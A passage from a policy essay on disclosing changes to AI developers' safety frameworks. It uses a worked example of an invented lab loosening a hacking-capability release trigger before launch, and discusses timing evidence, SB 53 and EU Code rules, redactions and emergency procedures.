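The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, or 40%, with a median delay of 99 days. At least one journal published every letter it received, and at least one published none. Goldacre and colleagues found that many editors misunderstood the guideline their own journals endorsed. Some editors disputed the project's methods. The editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that registry entries can be vague or out of date and warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an adequate guide to the quality of trial reporting.

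The editors made a fair point about the registries, which is a reason to demand precise entries. The 87% is the share of trials with undisclosed changes, but many of those trials may still have reached the right conclusion. COMPare also did not include a comparison with trials from before registration, so it cannot show whether registries had helped.

The project shows that a dated record is not enough if nobody has to check it. The registries made it possible to find the changes, but the journals had published the papers without catching them and then decided for themselves whether to print the corrections.

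The same could easily happen with safety frameworks. A developer might publish an incomplete list of changes, and an outsider who noticed the omission would have to rely on the developer to correct it. A regulator or independent reviewer should therefore compare each list with the old and new versions of the framework, and have the authority to attach a correction to the public record. This would not take many staff, since Zhu found only 19 revisions between labelled versions in about three years.

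### A specimen record

Larkmoor, an invented AI laboratory, tests its models on 200 hacking tasks. Its framework required stronger safeguards before release for any model that solved at least 40% of them. Its new model, Larkmoor 6, solved 104 tasks, or 52%, on 26 February. The laboratory raised that threshold from 40% to 55% on 9 March, two weeks before the planned release.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
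| Old text | "If a model solves 40% or more of the tasks, we will not release it until stronger safeguards are in place." |
| New text | "If a model solves 55% or more of the tasks, we will not release it until stronger safeguards are in place." |
| Direction | Looser; consequence unchanged |
| Reasons | Solutions to 30 of the 200 tasks are now online, so scores overstate ability. Larkmoor also monitors accounts better than when it chose 40%. |
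| Evidence | Larkmoor 6 solved all 30 leaked tasks and 74 of the other 170. Nobody has estimated the effect of the monitoring. |
| Who asked | Head of product, 2 March |
| Who approved | Chief executive, 9 March |
| Dissent | The head of testing wanted to drop the 30 leaked tasks and keep the trigger at 40%. |
| Models affected | Larkmoor 6: blocked until safeguards are ready under the old text, free to go under the new |
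| Effective date | 9 March; release planned for 23 March |
| Outside review | An outside tester confirmed the leak. Nobody outside Larkmoor assessed the new level. |

Readers can use the evidence entry to check how much of the increase the leak justifies. A model that solves 40% of the 170 tasks that did not leak solves 68 of them. If it also solves all 30 leaked tasks, its total is 98 out of 200, or 49%, so the leak justifies raising the trigger to 49% at most. Larkmoor 6 scored 52%, so it would still have needed the safeguards. It would also have needed them under the head of testing's proposal, because it solved 44% of the tasks that had not leaked (74/170).

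The other six points of the increase, from 49% to 55%, depend on the improved monitoring. The monitoring might justify them, but showing this would require an estimate of how much it reduces the risk, and Larkmoor has not made one.

Larkmoor could instead have published one sentence: "We have updated our hacking trigger to account for tasks whose solutions have appeared online." The sentence is true and gives a reason, so it might well satisfy SB 53. But it leaves out that the trigger was raised, by how much, that there was dissent, and that a particular model no longer met the trigger as a result.

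Under California law, Larkmoor would have until 8 April, 16 days after the release, to publish its justification. If 9 March were a Tuesday, a signatory of the EU Code would have to give the AI Office the new framework by 16 March, a week before the release. The AI Office could then ask questions before the release, but customers and outside researchers might still know nothing about the change.

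### What the dates add

A change made just before a release is more suspicious than one made in a month with no release. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more, here with invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of loosened triggers are changed under pressure, meaning that the laboratory loosened them because the old rule would have delayed a release. Suppose also that 60% of those changes come within two weeks of a release, compared with 10% of the others.

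Out of 100 such changes, 30 are made under pressure, and 18 of these come close to a release. Of the other 70, only 7 do. So 18 of the 25 closely timed changes were made under pressure:

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

Without the date of the decision, readers would have to keep their estimate at 30%. The announcement date isn't enough, because a developer with 30 days to publish can separate the announcement from the release by days or weeks.

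The result depends heavily on how often innocent changes happen close to a release. Staff are most likely to find mistakes in a rule while preparing a release, as Anthropic may have done before it first applied ASL-3. If 30% of innocent changes came within two weeks of a release, the probability would be 18/39, or 46%.

Other dates in the record can push the estimate up or down. Suppose that, among closely timed changes, staff ask for 85% of the pressured ones after they have seen the model's score, compared with 40% of the innocent ones. Larkmoor's head of product asked on 2 March, four days after the test. The probability then rises to about 85%:

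(18 × 0.85) / (18 × 0.85 + 7 × 0.40) = 15.3 / 18.1

If the request had come before the test, the probability would have fallen to 39% (2.7/6.9). An honest laboratory therefore gains from recording when people first asked for a change.

Timing is most useful for deciding which changes an outside reviewer should examine first. It doesn't show whether a change was right, because a laboratory under pressure can still correct a bad rule. The calculation from the leaked tasks is better evidence of whether this change was right.

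### Confidential and dangerous details

Some of the evidence behind a trigger should stay private. Publishing the 170 tasks that had not leaked would ruin Larkmoor's test, and solutions to them might help criminals. SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows that New York adopted the same rule.

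These grounds would cover the tasks, but they seem unlikely to cover the direction of a change or the date of its approval. It is less clear whether they cover the score, because competitors could use it to judge how good the model is. Larkmoor could withhold the score and still publish that the trigger went up and that the change allowed a model that the old rule would have blocked.

Someone outside the company should be able to check the redactions. SB 53 does not require developers to send anyone the unredacted framework, so outsiders may have no way to tell whether a redaction was justified. But the AI Office gets the full text under the EU Code. This access can make a difference, as it did when METR reviewed Anthropic's unredacted risk report.

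Staff may keep quiet if they expect their objections to be published. Job titles are enough for most entries, but in a small team even a title identifies someone. In that case, the record could say that a member of the testing team objected and give the objection in full. California protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a violation of SB 53, and large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. New York removed the employee protections from its own act in March, according to Cooley.

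### Urgent changes

Developers sometimes need to tighten a rule quickly. If Larkmoor found that models scoring 35% could already do serious damage, it should lower its trigger that day and write the record afterwards. A waiting period makes sense only for changes that loosen a rule. A looser trigger might take effect 14 days after the developer publishes the full entry. Larkmoor's change, published on 9 March, would then have taken effect on 23 March, and outsiders could have pointed out the gap between 49% and 55% before it did.

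A developer could try to avoid the wait by combining a looser trigger with a stricter safeguard and calling the whole change an improvement. The rule should therefore treat a mixed change as a loosening, as Zhu does when coding commitments.

Even loosening a limit can be urgent. During the ash closure of April 2010, waiting two weeks for the new limit would have been extremely expensive. An emergency procedure could allow a looser rule to start immediately if the organisation published a short entry the same day with the old and new text and the approver's position. The change would lapse after a few weeks unless the organisation completed the record.

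The EU Code already has a similar arrangement for the reports that developers must write about individual models. A signatory may deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith.

### Whether disclosure leads to weaker promises

Companies may respond to a stricter disclosure duty by promising less. A developer that promises only to keep risks "acceptable" would have almost no changes to list later, while one with 20 numerical triggers would have to explain every change to them. SB 53 adds to this incentive because it penalises developers that break their own framework but does not require any particular trigger.

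xAI's removal of its numerical limit on lying, six months after SB 53 took effect, fits this concern. But the limit had nearly blocked a release, which is reason enough to remove it without any new law.

Other companies moved in the opposite direction in the same period. Zhu found that Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened 10 commitments, weakened 6 and added 11, while Meta's revision that month strengthened 13, weakened 11 and added 57. These counts give equal weight to trivial and important commitments, and nobody knows what either company would have written without the law. Still, they suggest that a duty to explain revisions has not made every developer promise less.

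A requirement to list each change would also make it harder for a company to replace a number with a vague term such as "acceptable" unnoticed, because the list would have to include that change. The requirement would not fix a framework that was vague from the start. To address that, the law would need to set minimum contents, such as a stated trigger and consequence for each serious risk.

Lawmakers could also impose a duty that does not depend on a company's own promises. New York's original act banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have avoided the ban by writing a vaguer framework, but the March 2026 amendments removed the ban.
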